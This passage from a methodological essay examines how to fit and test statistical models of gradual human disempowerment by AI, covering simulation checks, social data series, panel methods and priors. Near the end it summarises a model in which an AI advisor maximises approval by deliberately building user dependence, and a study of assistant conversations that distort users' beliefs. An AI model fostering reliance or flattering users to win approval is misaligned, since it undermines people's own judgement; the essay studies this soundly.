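4. Record the average error of the estimates (their bias), how much they vary, how often the interval contains the true value and how often it excludes zero. Count failed fits and noise estimates of zero as results, instead of discarding them.
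5. Repeat the test with longer series, smaller measurement errors and a less steady adoption path, to see which would help most.

The test needs many data sets because a single one can easily mislead. In the study by Auger-Méthé and colleagues, about 70% of simulations showed no problem by their criterion, so an analyst who ran only one would probably have seen nothing wrong. With 1,000 data sets, the estimate of a 95% coverage rate has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points.

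Each synthetic data set needs its own draw of process noise. *A Data-Assimilation-Augmented Optimization Framework for Parameter Estimation in Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes a similar test with 1,000 synthetic data sets, but it simulates one path of a deterministic system and adds different measurement errors to it. That procedure suits a system with no randomness of its own, but in the disempowerment model it would give every data set the same political shocks and so leave out much of the uncertainty.

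If the true coupling is zero, a sound 95% interval should still exclude zero in about 5% of data sets, and each of these exclusions is a false alarm. If the true coupling is 2, the share of data sets in which the interval excludes zero is the power of the analysis to detect the coupling. With the standard error of 1.32 from the 20-year example, that power is only about 33%. With ten years of data and the same correlation between adoption and economic influence, it is about 9%, little more than the false-alarm rate.

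Low power also exaggerates the effects that researchers find. In the 20-year example, an estimate has to be above about 2.6 before its interval excludes zero on the positive side. The estimates above this threshold average about 3.5, although the true coupling is 2. If researchers published only these estimates, the published couplings would be over 70% too large on average.

The Kalman likelihood has none of the errors that particles introduce, so an analyst can use it to tell poor data from poor computation. The search could still stop too early, but this is easy to check because the analyst knows the true parameters. The maximum likelihood cannot be lower than the likelihood at the true values, so a fit with a lower likelihood has not reached the maximum. If searches from several starting points pass this check and the couplings are still very uncertain, the cause is probably the data.

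The linear version also takes far less computation. With iterated filtering, profiling all six couplings for a thousand data sets would require simulating about 24 trillion years. The Kalman filter needs only one pass through twenty years of data for each set of parameter values. After the linear test, the analyst can run a particle filter on a few of the same data sets and compare its log-likelihoods with the exact ones from the Kalman filter. The last step is to simulate and refit a few cases with the full nonlinear model to check that the linear approximation has not changed the conclusions.

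After fitting real data, the analyst should simulate and refit again with parameter values close to the estimates. Auger-Méthé and colleagues also suggest calculating intervals from the refitted values, a method called the parametric bootstrap. The middle 95% of the refitted couplings gives a 95% interval. If the original estimates are poor, the simulated data sets will be too, so it is sensible to also simulate from other parameter values that fit the real data almost as well.

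A fit to real data can still be wrong after the method passes this test, because the simulated society follows the model and the real one may not. The analyst can partly check for this by simulating data with a feature that the fitted model lacks, such as a steady political trend unrelated to AI or the economy. In the best case above, allowing for such a trend raises the standard error after 20 years from 0.19 to 0.39. Leaving out a trend that exists biases the coupling estimate, and the interval doesn't account for that bias.

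## Annual societal series and the models fitted to them

Testing the disempowerment model on simulated data requires a realistic number of years and realistic measurement errors, and both depend on which published series the analyst would use. No series directly measures human influence over the economy, politics or culture. The table lists some possible proxies, along with a measure of AI adoption. The last column gives the number of readings each series should have from January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release, to early October 2026, if it kept to its usual schedule.

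| Part of the model | Series | First year | Frequency | Readings since January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | US labour share (Bureau of Labor Statistics) | 1947 | quarterly | 14 |
| Politics | Liberal democracy index (V-Dem) | 1789 | annual | 3 |
| Culture | Confidence in US institutions (Gallup) | 1973 | now annual | 4 |
| Culture | Trust in other people (US General Social Survey) | 1972 | now about every two years | 1 |
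| AI adoption | US firms using AI (Census Bureau) | 2023 | every two weeks | about 75, under two wordings |

An annual model has a full set of readings only for years in which every domain has data. If Gallup's figures are used for culture, those years are 2023, 2024 and 2025, which gives nine readings for 18 unknowns. Data from earlier decades would help to estimate the process noise and perhaps the couplings, but they contain almost no information about the effects of AI adoption. They could also be misleading, because if AI removes governments' need for workers and taxpayers, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, a coupling estimated from 1973 to 2022 describes a relationship that AI is ending.

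The series are also imperfect substitutes for human influence. The labour share, which is the part of output paid to workers, would fall if AI replaced them, but higher rents or weaker competition can also lower it. It also leaves out the influence people have as owners and consumers. V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy) asks experts to rate political institutions such as elections and courts. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* describes a future in which elections continue while representatives ratify recommendations from systems they cannot follow. In that future, a democracy index might stay high as real influence disappears. Trust is probably the weakest of the three, because people can trust an institution that no longer answers to them and distrust one they control.

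V-Dem publishes an uncertainty range with each score, which a state-space model can use as an outside estimate of the observation noise. But many of the same experts rate a country year after year, so their errors may persist, while the running example assumes that errors are independent from year to year.

The same *Policy myopia* paper suggests indicators more closely related to the thesis, such as how often people challenge an AI system's recommendations and how long policy experts stay in jobs devoted to preventing crises. These would be worth collecting, but they also need careful interpretation. For example, officials may stop challenging recommendations because they have lost the ability to judge them or because the recommendations have improved.

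### A faster measure of AI adoption

The US Census Bureau has asked firms about AI every two weeks since September 2023 in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The share that said they had used AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in autumn 2023 to about 10% two years later. In November 2025 the Bureau changed the question to cover use in any business function, and the share jumped to around 18%. It has since risen four percentage points in eight months, to 22%, according to *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026).

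A model that ignored the new wording would treat the jump as a near-doubling of adoption within weeks. There are two simple ways to join the two parts of the series, and they give different histories:

- Multiplying the old figures by 1.8 puts adoption in autumn 2023 at about 7%, so it has more than tripled since then.
- Adding eight percentage points to the old figures puts it at about 12%, so it has not quite doubled.

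The choice matters because the running example takes adoption as known, and the shape of the adoption path affects how well an analyst can separate adoption's direct effect from a coupling. It is unclear even whether growth has recently sped up or slowed. Adoption rose by about a quarter of a percentage point a month under the old question and half a point a month under the new one, but proportional growth fell from about 4% a month to 2.5%.

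Estimating the effect of the new wording would add a nineteenth unknown. The survey is frequent enough to estimate the size of the jump well, but it does little to help estimate the couplings, because its seventy-five readings measure adoption, not politics.

### The case for modelling whole societies

Some researchers have fitted models to societies for decades and believe the results justify the effort. Peter Turchin, who works on structural-demographic theory, argues that historians should make predictions that later data can contradict. According to the theory, which builds on work by Jack Goldstone, unrest grows when wages stagnate, when too many ambitious people compete for positions of power, and when the state's finances weaken. Turchin's political stress index multiplies measures of these three pressures.

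In a short 2010 *Nature* article, *Political instability may be a contributor in the coming decade*, Turchin predicted rising instability in the United States and Western Europe. Turchin and Korotayev (2020) checked the prediction in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade* and found large increases in anti-government demonstrations and riots in the United States, the United Kingdom and several other Western European countries.

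A public forecast made ten years ahead is better evidence than a close fit to old data, and few theories of society have produced one. However, this forecast was only of direction, and these countries shared a financial crisis and much of their news, so their outcomes were far from independent. If unrest had been as likely to fall as to rise, one correct forecast would at most double the odds of the theory relative to a coin toss. The index also combines measured trends by a formula. It is not a fitted state-space model and has no likelihood that accounts for both process noise and observation noise, so its success provides little evidence about whether annual data can determine coupling strengths.

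World3, the simulation behind *The Limits to Growth* (1972), links population, food, industry, natural resources and pollution through feedback loops. Its supporters argue that these loops, rather than any single trend, determine whether growth ends in collapse. Their best evidence is that the world has stayed fairly close to some of the model's scenarios for decades. *Update to limits to growth* (Herrington, 2021) compared several scenarios with recent data and found the closest agreement with two. One leads to a collapse caused by pollution, and the other avoids collapse through rapid technological progress. The two had barely diverged by the time of the comparison, so the fit could not show which to expect.

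*Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel and colleagues, 2023) used an iterative search to adjust World3's parameters to historical data. The recalibrated model still overshoots and collapses, but most of its peaks are higher and come a few years later. World3 has no process noise, so the search compares one deterministic path with each historical series. It gives a best set of parameters, but an analyst would need a likelihood profile or a posterior to learn which other sets fit nearly as well. The recalibrated forecast is also too recent to have been checked against later data.

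Economists have come closest to what the disempowerment model would require. Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez (2007), in *Estimating Macroeconomic Models*, used a particle filter to estimate a model of the US business cycle from quarterly data for 1955 to 2000. They argued that the usual linear approximation, which allows a Kalman filter, removes features that economists want to study, such as changes over time in the size of economic shocks. They found strong evidence of such changes. The paper was meant to estimate and compare models, not to test forecasts.

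This work shows that particle filters can handle aggregate social data, but it used about 180 quarterly observations, nine times as many time points as a 20-year annual series. It also relied on economic theory to constrain the model. In a business-cycle model, households and firms plan ahead according to explicit equations, so a handful of parameters for preferences and technology determines how output, investment and hours worked move together. Nobody has a comparable theory of how culture affects politics, so the running example needs a separate parameter for each of its six couplings.

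### Sixteen surveys of Basque attitudes to ETA

Opinion data are much closer in length to the AI-era series. Cortés, Santonja and colleagues (2014), in *A probabilistic estimation and prediction technique for dynamic continuous social science models*, studied attitudes in the Basque Country to ETA, the armed separatist group. They used 16 half-yearly surveys from May 2005 to November 2012, with 1,200 or 1,800 interviews in each, and divided the population into supporters (A₁), rejectors (A₂) and people with no declared position (A₃). In their model, people change groups at rates that depend on the sizes of both groups. For supporters, the equation is

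dA₁/dt = −γ₁₂A₁A₂ − γ₁₃A₁A₃.

The model began with six rates, one for each direction of movement between each pair of groups. Only the difference between the two rates in each pair affects the totals, which leaves three parameters. If γ₁₂ is zero, for example, there may be no movement between supporters and rejectors, or a lot of movement that cancels out. Interviewing the same people twice could distinguish these cases, but surveys of this kind could not, however many were run.

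The fitting procedure had four steps:

1. Draw a new set of 16 surveys at random, using the published percentages and sample sizes.
2. Find the three rates that best fit this artificial set, according to a χ² test for each group.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and discard every fit with a p-value below 0.05.
4. Keep the best-fitting sets of rates, choosing how many so that the spread of the model's paths matches the spread of the surveys as closely as possible.

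After the third step, 4,990 sets of rates remained. Each set came from a different artificial version of the data, so they are not 4,990 different explanations of the same surveys. Many may be close to one another and differ only because of sampling error. To find out how well the real surveys determine the rates, Cortés and colleagues would have had to compare how well different rates fit those surveys, for example with a likelihood profile.

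The test also appears to have been far too lenient. A χ² test requires counts of people, but the procedure described compares percentages, which makes the statistic 12 times too small when there are 1,200 interviews. In May 2007, 14% of respondents had no declared position. Suppose the model predicted 9%, about the top of the range in its later forecasts. That survey would add (14 − 9)² / 9 = 2.8 to the statistic using percentages, but (168 − 108)² / 108 = 33 using counts. The 5% cutoff for 16 surveys is about 25, so this survey alone would reject the fit.

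Cortés and colleagues acknowledge that the model did not match the surveys of November 2006 and May 2007, when the share of rejectors fell to 86% and then 84%. They attribute the change to events in those months, including a wave of vandalism, ETA's bombing of Madrid's Barajas airport, and the return of a court-contested nationalist party to some local ballots. The model has no process noise, so it cannot represent a sudden event. The surveys also cannot show whether opinions changed, because the group with no declared position includes people who refused to answer, and a violent winter may have made more people reluctant to tell an interviewer what they thought.

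The fourth step leaves the forecasts with 95% bands that have no clear meaning, because Cortés and colleagues chose the number of parameter sets to make the bands resemble the survey errors. In their main run they kept 77 sets, and in two repeats they kept 129 and 84. They did have one new survey to check against, from May 2013, and all three of its figures fell inside the bands. A simple average of the 16 earlier surveys, however, would have come closer for every group:

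| Group | Survey, May 2013 | Model's mean forecast | Average of the earlier surveys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 3% | 3.1% | 3.06% |
| Rejection | 89% | 90.7% | 89.9% |
| No declared position | 8% | 6.2% | 7.0% |

One survey is not enough to show which forecast is better in general, but the comparison gives no reason to think that the mechanism improved the forecast. Simple benchmarks similarly exposed the weaknesses of the models of cholera in Haiti. When a series is stable, almost any model that predicts little change will seem to succeed.

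### Calm and turbulent phases in 170 countries

Civil unrest provides longer annual series. In *Phase Transitions of Civil Unrest across Countries and Time*, Braha (2023) fitted a separate hidden-state model to each of 170 countries, using data from 1946 to 2017. The data come from the archive that Turchin and Korotayev used, which counts eight kinds of event, from demonstrations to revolutions, mainly as reported in the *New York Times*. Braha weighted the counts by severity, combined them and took the logarithm of the result.

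The hidden state is the country's current phase, such as calm or turbulent. Each year the country stays in its phase or switches, with fixed probabilities, and the observed level of unrest comes from a normal distribution for that phase. Because there are only a few possible phases, a computer can calculate the likelihood exactly, without particles, by adding up the probabilities of all possible histories. A model with two phases has eight parameters.

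Braha chose the number of phases with the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters, and found two phases in 81 countries, three in five and one in 64. With one phase, each year is an independent draw, so there are no dynamics to estimate. Those 64 countries may still have had calm and turbulent periods. With 72 years of data, a second phase has to raise the log-likelihood by at least 10.7 units to be selected, and a real but modest difference between phases could easily fall short of that.

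Even a successful fit, such as Spain's, can leave much uncertainty about how a country moves between phases. Spain's estimated chance of staying in the turbulent phase from one year to the next is 94%, and its chance of staying in the calm phase is 87%. A country with those probabilities would spend about 49 of 72 years in the turbulent phase and leave it about three times. Even if an analyst could see the phases directly, three departures in 49 years would be compatible with a yearly probability of leaving anywhere from about 1% to 17%, so the average turbulent phase could last from 6 to 80 years. The 72 readings are still plenty for estimating the typical level of unrest in each phase.

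Braha tested the fitted models by comparing the distribution of unrest they generate with the distribution in the data, and found good agreement. This is a weak test of the dynamics, because shuffling the years into a random order would leave the data's distribution unchanged. The test also used the same data as the fit. Braha presents forecasting as a possible future use of the model, so the model has no out-of-sample record yet.

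Years with no reported events pose another difficulty because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Braha recorded these years as missing, reasoning that newspapers had probably overlooked minor unrest. That may be right, but a year without reports is still evidence of calm. An index of human influence would require the same kind of choice wherever its sources record nothing.

The model does help distinguish a lasting change from a bad year, which is a problem in any annual social series. It places Iran's 2009 protests within a calm phase that ran from 1982 to 2015, and the upheaval that began in Egypt in late 2010 at the start of a turbulent phase. Both were dramatic at the time, and the algorithm could distinguish them only because it had data from the years that followed. An analyst watching AI's effects in 2026 would not have such later data.

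With far more data, researchers can estimate many more probabilities. *Quantifying the 'end of history' through a Bayesian Markov-chain approach* (Klimm, 2022) uses yearly scores for 193 countries between 1800 and 2018, with an average of 89 years for each. The scores place political regimes on a 21-point scale from full autocracy to full democracy, and the model gives the probability of moving from any point to any other. Klimm treated the scores as exact, so the model has no hidden state, and assumed that all countries follow the same probabilities. Pooling the countries under this assumption gives about 17,000 country-years.

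The model implies that in the long run about 46% of countries will be full democracies at any one time, and that the share of autocracies will rise until 2063 before it falls. Klimm notes that these figures depend on past regime changes being representative of future ones. That assumption is false if the disempowerment thesis is correct, so the estimates are more useful as a description of how regimes behaved before AI than as a forecast of how they will behave with it.

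### Formal models of lost influence

Researchers have written equations for disempowerment mostly to clarify the idea or prove something about it. Four recent models resemble parts of the running example, and some would be easier to fit to data than others.

RAND's model, by Alvin Moon and Benjamin Boudreaux, represents decisions using decisive coalitions, the groups that can settle an outcome if their members agree. People can lose influence because fewer of them take part, or because AI systems gain a share of the decision or control which options reach the people who decide. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small they can be and who is in them.

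In a committee of five that decides by majority, for example, any three members can settle a question, so there are ten smallest decisive coalitions. If AI systems take two of the seats, there are still ten, but only one consists entirely of people. If they take a third seat, they can decide without any human vote, so the human veto disappears in that single step even though the number of humans has fallen steadily from five to two. At the extreme, the model ends with one smallest coalition deciding everything.

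RAND's summary presents the measures as something to monitor in future and does not describe fitting them to data. Organisations with written voting rules could calculate them now. It would be much harder to calculate them for a government department where an official formally approves whatever a system recommends, because the analyst would first have to judge whether that approval still counts as a decision.

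In *Fragility and regime stability in a state–society dynamic model*, Colonescu (2026) treats the capacity of the state and the power of society as two quantities that change continuously. Each grows through investment, decays without it, and is reduced by the contest with the other. Depending on their starting values, the two may develop together, or the country may end up with a despotic state or a weak one. The balanced path lies within a corridor, and Colonescu shows that larger random shocks make a country more likely to leave that corridor.

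The model does not concern AI, but its two variables affect each other and it includes process noise, so adding a rule for how yearly indices arise from these variables would make it a state-space model. The abstract reports mathematical results but no fit to data. Fitting the model would also be hard because a country that stays inside the corridor provides almost no information about where the edge is, a problem the linear examples in earlier sections do not have. Anyone worried about irreversible loss would most want to know where that edge is.

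*Policy myopia* models decline most directly. An institution's capacity to challenge AI decisions falls each year by 8% times the share of decisions it delegates, and by another 9% if it leaves that capacity unused. As capacity falls, the institution delegates more. In the simulations, capacity passes a point of no return after about 18 years, or 25 if people have formal ways to contest decisions.

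These dates depend on two rates taken from other literature, and the reasoning behind them is unsound. The paper cites studies that supposedly show a loss of 10–20% of complex skills per month without practice, and treats this as support for a yearly rate of about 9%. But a loss of 10% a month compounds to 72% a year. One of the studies cited for this loss is titled *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*. The paper also describes a check against historical institutional data, but it did not estimate the rates from a series. The simulation is a clear statement of how a spiral might work, but its figure of 18 years should carry no weight as a forecast.

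Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, studies a single person who receives advice from an AI. The hidden state is ε, the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice, and it changes with every round of conversation:

ε(t+1) = (1 − δ)ε(t) + η[1 − ε(t)].

Here η is how strongly a message builds reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. An honest, helpful answer earns the advisor the most approval from the person now, but a message that builds dependence may earn more later, because people who already rely on the advisor rate its answers more highly.

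In the numerical example, a message that builds dependence lowers approval by 0.1 units and raises reliance from zero to 1%. Each extra percentage point of reliance adds 0.01 units in every later round. The advisor gives each round 5% less weight than the one before, so building dependence produces a net gain only if at least 15 more rounds follow. The advisor's best policy is therefore to give the helpful answer throughout a 15-round session, but to start by building dependence in a 16-round session. If the conversation never resets and reliance does not fade, the best policy is to build dependence for 64 rounds, until the person follows the advice about 47% of the time.

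Oberman proves these results and fits no data. The model assumes that a person either follows the advice or acts as they would have anyway, so it omits the common case of someone who listens and then forms a different plan. It also omits the loss of skill through lack of practice, and it covers only one relationship at a time. Oberman points out that an institution that limits AI's influence consists of people who use AI themselves, so the guarantees do not extend to society as a whole.

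This model would be the easiest of the four to fit, because conversations supply many readings quickly. Under constant encouragement, reliance levels off at η / (η + δ), and how quickly it gets there depends on η + δ. A record long enough to show both the level and the speed would determine both parameters. If the record stopped during the early rise, it would mostly determine η, and the analyst could not tell whether reliance would settle at 30% or 90%.

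### A week of conversations with Claude

Data of roughly this kind already exist. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. At the time of the study, two of the four authors were at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, co-wrote the original paper on gradual disempowerment. The four looked for conversations that could lead people to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that are not their own, or act in ways that do not reflect their values.

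AI models read the conversations to protect users' privacy. One filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. The most common severe problem was the potential to distort someone's view of reality, for instance by confirming a belief in a conspiracy against them. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or roughly 1,100. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%, than in those about software development, at under 1%.

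With 1.5 million conversations, the sampling error on a figure like 0.076% is tiny, but the classification error may not be. Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95% of the ratings they checked were within one level of a human's rating. By that standard, rating a moderate case as severe counts as a success. If the classifier wrongly marked one conversation in 2,000 as severe, it would produce about 750 false cases, well over half of all the conversations marked severe. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise.

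Their results offer some support for one of Oberman's assumptions. Among conversations users rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more approval than average. This fits the idea that reliance raises approval, but it could equally mean that people enjoy being agreed with.

For a model of change over time, the whole week is one observation. Sharma and colleagues also examined feedback that users submitted between late 2024 and late 2025, and found that moderate or severe cases became more common, especially after May 2025. They are unsure why. New versions of Claude came out around then, and the mix of people submitting feedback may also have changed. They published their classification instructions, so Anthropic or another company could repeat the measurement every week and build a long series fairly soon.

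Such a series would still describe individuals, not institutions. By the study's definition, people are empowered if they see their situation accurately and act on their own values, however few options they have. A worker who has lost a job to a machine and understands this would not count as disempowered, nor would a voter whose government no longer needs taxes from wages. The conversations also come from people who chose to talk to one company's assistant, so they leave out decisions that a bank, ministry or newspaper has handed to AI without any conversation. In the running example, the conversations might eventually help measure one part of human influence over culture, but they do not directly measure the economy or politics, so they cannot show how strongly either affects the other.

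## Adding information through country panels, fixed parameters and priors

In the running example, 20 years of exact measurements from one country can give a standard error of 1.32 for the coupling from the economy to politics, because AI adoption and economic losses rise together. To improve the estimate, an analyst can add data from other countries or earlier decades, or use outside knowledge. Simplifying the model or measuring more often may also help.

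### Shared and country-specific parameters

A panel is a set of similar time series from several units, such as countries. As Bretó, Wheeler and colleagues (2024) explain in *panelPomp*, when each series is short, inference about any one of them has to draw on the whole panel. Every unit has its own hidden state, but some parameters are shared, which means that they have the same value in every unit. Others are unit-specific. If the units evolve independently, the likelihood of the panel is the product of the likelihoods of its units:

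L(φ, ψ₁, …, ψ_U) = ∏ᵤ Lᵤ(φ, ψᵤ),

where φ stands for the shared parameters and ψᵤ for those of unit u.

Thirty countries with three readings a year for 20 years give 1,800 readings. If every country had its own 18 unknowns, there would be 540 unknowns and no gain. If only the three starting values differed between countries, there would be 105 unknowns, or about 17 readings for each. The coupling's standard error would fall from 1.32 to 1.32 / √30 = 0.24, and an estimate of 2 would have an interval from about 1.5 to 2.5.

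Pooling data across places can narrow the estimate of a parameter they share. *Panel data analysis via mechanistic models* (Bretó, Ionides and King, 2018) used 249 monthly counts of paralysis from polio in each of 48 U.S. states and Washington, D.C. Earlier researchers had fitted each state separately, and their estimates of the share of infections that led to a reported case of paralysis ranged from 0.25% to 3%. With one value shared by all 49 places, the 95% interval was 1.6% to 2.0%.

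Part of that precision comes from assuming that the share was the same everywhere. This is reasonable for a biological response to a virus, although reporting could still have differed between states. It is much less reasonable to assume that an economic loss affects politics the same way in Norway and Nigeria. *A tutorial on panel data analysis using partially observed Markov processes* (2024) treats the choice of which parameters to share as a scientific question.

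Random effects are a compromise in which each country's coupling is a random draw from a common distribution, and the analyst estimates its mean and spread instead of 30 separate couplings. If true couplings varied between countries with a standard deviation of 1, the average coupling would have a standard error of 0.30. But if the average were 2, a country outside the panel could still have a coupling anywhere from about 0 to 4.

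Bretó, Ionides and King also analysed a panel with series as short as those of the AI era. It contained four half-yearly counts of sexual contacts from each of 882 men. The men shared all six parameters, and random effects allowed for differences between them. The panel made it possible to estimate how often a man's behaviour changed, for which four counts from one man would hardly be enough. A panel of countries would be much smaller, since there are fewer than 200 in the world.

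Extra countries are also a poor substitute for extra years if the losses grow slowly. When economic influence falls by one point a year, the early losses are so small that the first four yearly changes contain only about a ninety-sixth of the information in the first 20. Other things being equal, it would take about 96 independent countries observed for four years to match one country observed for 20.

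### Panel iterated filtering

Running one particle filter on 30 countries at once risks weight collapse. The panel iterated filter of Bretó and colleagues avoids this by joining the countries' series end to end and going through them with IF2, the iterated filtering algorithm:

1. It filters the first country's series, perturbing the shared parameters and that country's own parameters.
2. It carries the parameter swarm on to the next country, draws new starting states and filters that country's series.
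3. After the last country, it shrinks the perturbations and starts again with the first.

Each weight then depends on one country's readings, however many countries there are. But every particle also carries the other countries' parameters, so resampling on French data copies some Japanese parameter values and discards others, even though the French data contain no direct information about them.

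This causes parameter depletion. With 30 countries and 20 years, the last country's values are resampled 580 times before the filter reaches that country's first reading. Even if all the weights were equal, random resampling would leave only about four of 1,000 original values. Bretó and colleagues reduced the depletion by adding separate searches for each unit's own parameters. In a simulated panel of 50 animal populations, the search then ended about 3 log-likelihood units below the true maximum, compared with about 28 before.

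*Iterating marginalized Bayes maps for likelihood maximization* (Wheeler, Abkemeier and Ionides, 2025) presents a marginalised version that resamples only the shared parameters and those of the current unit, so Japan's values stay the same while the filter processes France's data. This breaks up associations between the shared parameters and the other units' parameters, which introduces a small bias.

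They tested both versions on weekly measles reports from 20 UK towns between 1950 and 1964. The model has 12 parameters per town, and they ran 36 searches for each of three ways of sharing them. In the two cases with little sharing, the marginalised filter's best log-likelihood was 70 to 105 units higher than the other version's, or about 4 or 5 units per town. The advantage was about half as large when the towns shared seven of the 12 parameters. These results only compare algorithms and don't test theories of measles, but a search that stops 70 units below the maximum log-likelihood can make a profile interval useless.

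The marginalised filter also did better in simulated panels with as few as 20 readings per unit, but its theoretical support is narrower. Wheeler and colleagues prove that it reaches the maximum if the likelihood is normal and the estimates of shared and unit-specific parameters are not too strongly correlated. For 30 identical units with one parameter of each kind, the correlation has to be below about 0.35. Suppose countries shared a coupling but each had its own direct effect of AI adoption. In the example with a standard error of 1.32, the absolute correlation between those two estimates is about 0.99. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method might still work, but an analyst would have to check this on simulated data.

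### Four species in eight buckets

Yang, Wheeler and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic models for panel data*, fitted a model to a panel of short series from an experiment on interacting species. In the original experiment, researchers filled 15-litre buckets with water, algae and water fleas, and added a parasitic fungus to some. One treatment combined the alga, the fungus, a native water flea and an invasive one. Judging by the parameter counts, it had eight buckets. The researchers sampled each bucket ten times, five days apart, and the analysis used four counts from each sample. That gives 320 counts for estimating 26 parameters. The model's hidden state had eight variables, including unmeasured amounts of food and fungal spores.

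The model fitted well, with a log-likelihood of −880.6, compared with −932.6 for a statistical benchmark with a cubic trend and 24 parameters, and −2,483.5 for an earlier model without process noise. The benchmark was fairly easy to beat because, unlike the benchmark for cholera in Haiti, it did not use the previous count to predict the next one.

In this treatment, Yang and colleagues found no need for bucket-specific parameters, because process noise could account for the differences between buckets. This is encouraging for panels, since ten samples from one bucket would have been too few to estimate 26 parameters. But in another treatment, with the native species and the fungus, letting the death rate of infected fleas differ between buckets raised the log-likelihood by 18.6 units for seven extra parameters. Yang and colleagues call the improvement marginal and suggest that Monte Carlo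 error may explain it. That seems doubtful, because they report a standard error of only 0.35 for log-likelihood estimates in their main analysis. Countries probably need different parameters too, since even buckets prepared to the same recipe may need them.

Pooling also left some parameters undetermined. The 95% interval for the invasive species' birth rate ran from 174 young per million algal cells eaten to infinity, and the interval for its feeding rate started at zero. Their product was much better determined, with an interval from 0.045 to 0.069. Removing the native species helped more than pooling did. In the buckets without it, the interval for the birth rate ran from 94 to 1,630. Economists and political scientists can seldom remove one part of a society to see how the others behave.

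One estimate implies that infected fleas feed about 22 times as fast as healthy ones, which contradicts earlier observations that infection slows feeding. Yang and colleagues suggest that fleas that feed faster swallow more spores and so are more likely to become infected. A coupling estimate could mislead in the same way. If countries with weakening democracies allowed firms to replace workers faster, a model without that link might attribute the political decline to the economic loss.

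### When countries share the same shocks

Panel models assume that the units barely affect one another. Bretó and colleagues could defend this assumption for polio because most people catch an infection from someone in their own community. It is harder to defend for countries whose people use the same AI systems, trade in the same markets and read the same social media.

If the errors in n countries' estimates have correlation r, the average of those estimates is only as precise as the average of n / [1 + (n − 1)r] independent ones. With 30 countries and a correlation of 0.5, this is 30 / 15.5, or about 1.9. The table applies this to the coupling estimate, using a single-country standard error of 1.32. The last column is for an analyst who wrongly treats the 30 countries as independent.

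| Correlation | Independent countries that 30 are worth | Independent countries that 190 are worth | Standard error with 30 | How often the 95% interval contains the true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 190 | 0.24 | 95% |
| 0.1 | 7.7 | 9.5 | 0.48 | 68% |
| 0.2 | 4.4 | 4.9 | 0.63 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 0.95 | 38% |

At a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of countries would provide only as much information as two independent ones. The analyst's interval would be about a quarter of the proper width, so if the true coupling were zero, the analyst would wrongly detect one 62% of the time. A joint model could include the shared shocks, but it would need a filter designed for linked units.

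### Why differences in timing help

The 1.9 figure applies to an average across countries. Comparing countries with each other cancels out any shock that affects them all equally. Suppose a global recession lowers political log-odds by 0.15 in two countries. One has also lost ten points of economic influence to AI, which lowers its political log-odds by a further 0.20. From that country's total fall of 0.35 alone, we would estimate a coupling of 3.5. Subtracting the other country's fall leaves 0.20, which gives the correct coupling of 2.

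The comparison requires one country to experience the losses before the other. Suppose that economic influence falls by one point a year in both, but starts falling later in the second. Suppose also that the political shocks have a correlation of 0.5, the analyst allows for any common shock in each year, and the direct effect of adoption is known. Over 20 years, the standard error is 0.27 with a delay of ten years, 0.77 with a delay of three years, and 2.2 with a delay of one year. With no delay, the comparison gives no information.

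Delays between countries may be short, because companies can release an AI system in many countries on the same day. Measuring them would also require surveys with the same wording, since the new US question alone changed measured adoption by more than a year's growth.

Differences in when countries adopt AI do not separate the coupling from the direct effect of adoption, because a country that adopts earlier gets both effects earlier. To separate them, the analyst needs countries where similar adoption causes different economic losses, perhaps because one protects jobs more strongly. Suppose adoption follows the same straight line in two countries, but economic influence falls by one point a year in one and by half a point a year in the other. Neither series alone could determine the coupling, but with the same correlated shocks, their difference gives an estimate of it with a standard error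 of 0.37.

That result requires the direct effect to be the same in both countries. If it were larger by 0.1 in the country with the bigger losses, the estimated coupling would be too high by 1, and more years of the same trends would not reveal the error. Countries with laws that protect jobs may well also have strong unions or courts that protect politics directly. Influence across borders can also bias the comparison. If AI-generated propaganda in one country reaches its neighbour, both decline and the comparison underestimates the effect.

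### How much the prior decides

Outside knowledge can determine parameters that more data of the same kind cannot. Yang and colleagues fixed the number of spores an infected flea produces at a value from earlier research, because their counts could determine only the product of that number and the infection rate. Fixing a parameter amounts to giving it a prior with a standard deviation of zero.

A less extreme prior can still outweigh the data. Suppose that an analyst gives the coupling a normal prior with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that the data alone would give a standard error of 1.32. The precision of each source is 1 divided by its variance, and the precisions add up:

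1 / 0.5² + 1 / 1.32² = 4 + 0.57 = 4.57.

The posterior standard deviation is 1 / √4.57, or 0.47, which is well below 1.32 but only slightly below the 0.5 that the analyst assumed. The prior supplies 87% of the precision and the data 13%. With the same mix of trends, the two would carry equal weight only after about 39 years.

In the next table, three analysts use the same data, which give an estimate of 2. Their priors have the same standard deviation but different means.

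| Prior mean | Posterior mean | 95% posterior interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| 0 | 0.25 | −0.7 to 1.2 |
| −2 | −1.5 | −2.4 to −0.6 |

One would report a downward spiral, another no clear effect, and the third would report that the public responds to economic losses by increasing its control over government. A wider prior, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, would reflect that disagreement better. The posterior mean would then be 1.4 and the interval −0.8 to 3.5, so the prior would add little information to the data.

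Readers could see the prior's influence if analysts published four things:

- the prior and posterior standard deviations side by side, here 0.50 and 0.47;
- the estimate and interval from the likelihood alone, preferably with the full profile;
- the results under priors that favour a positive, a zero and a negative coupling;
- the source of every fixed value, and how far the couplings move when that value changes.

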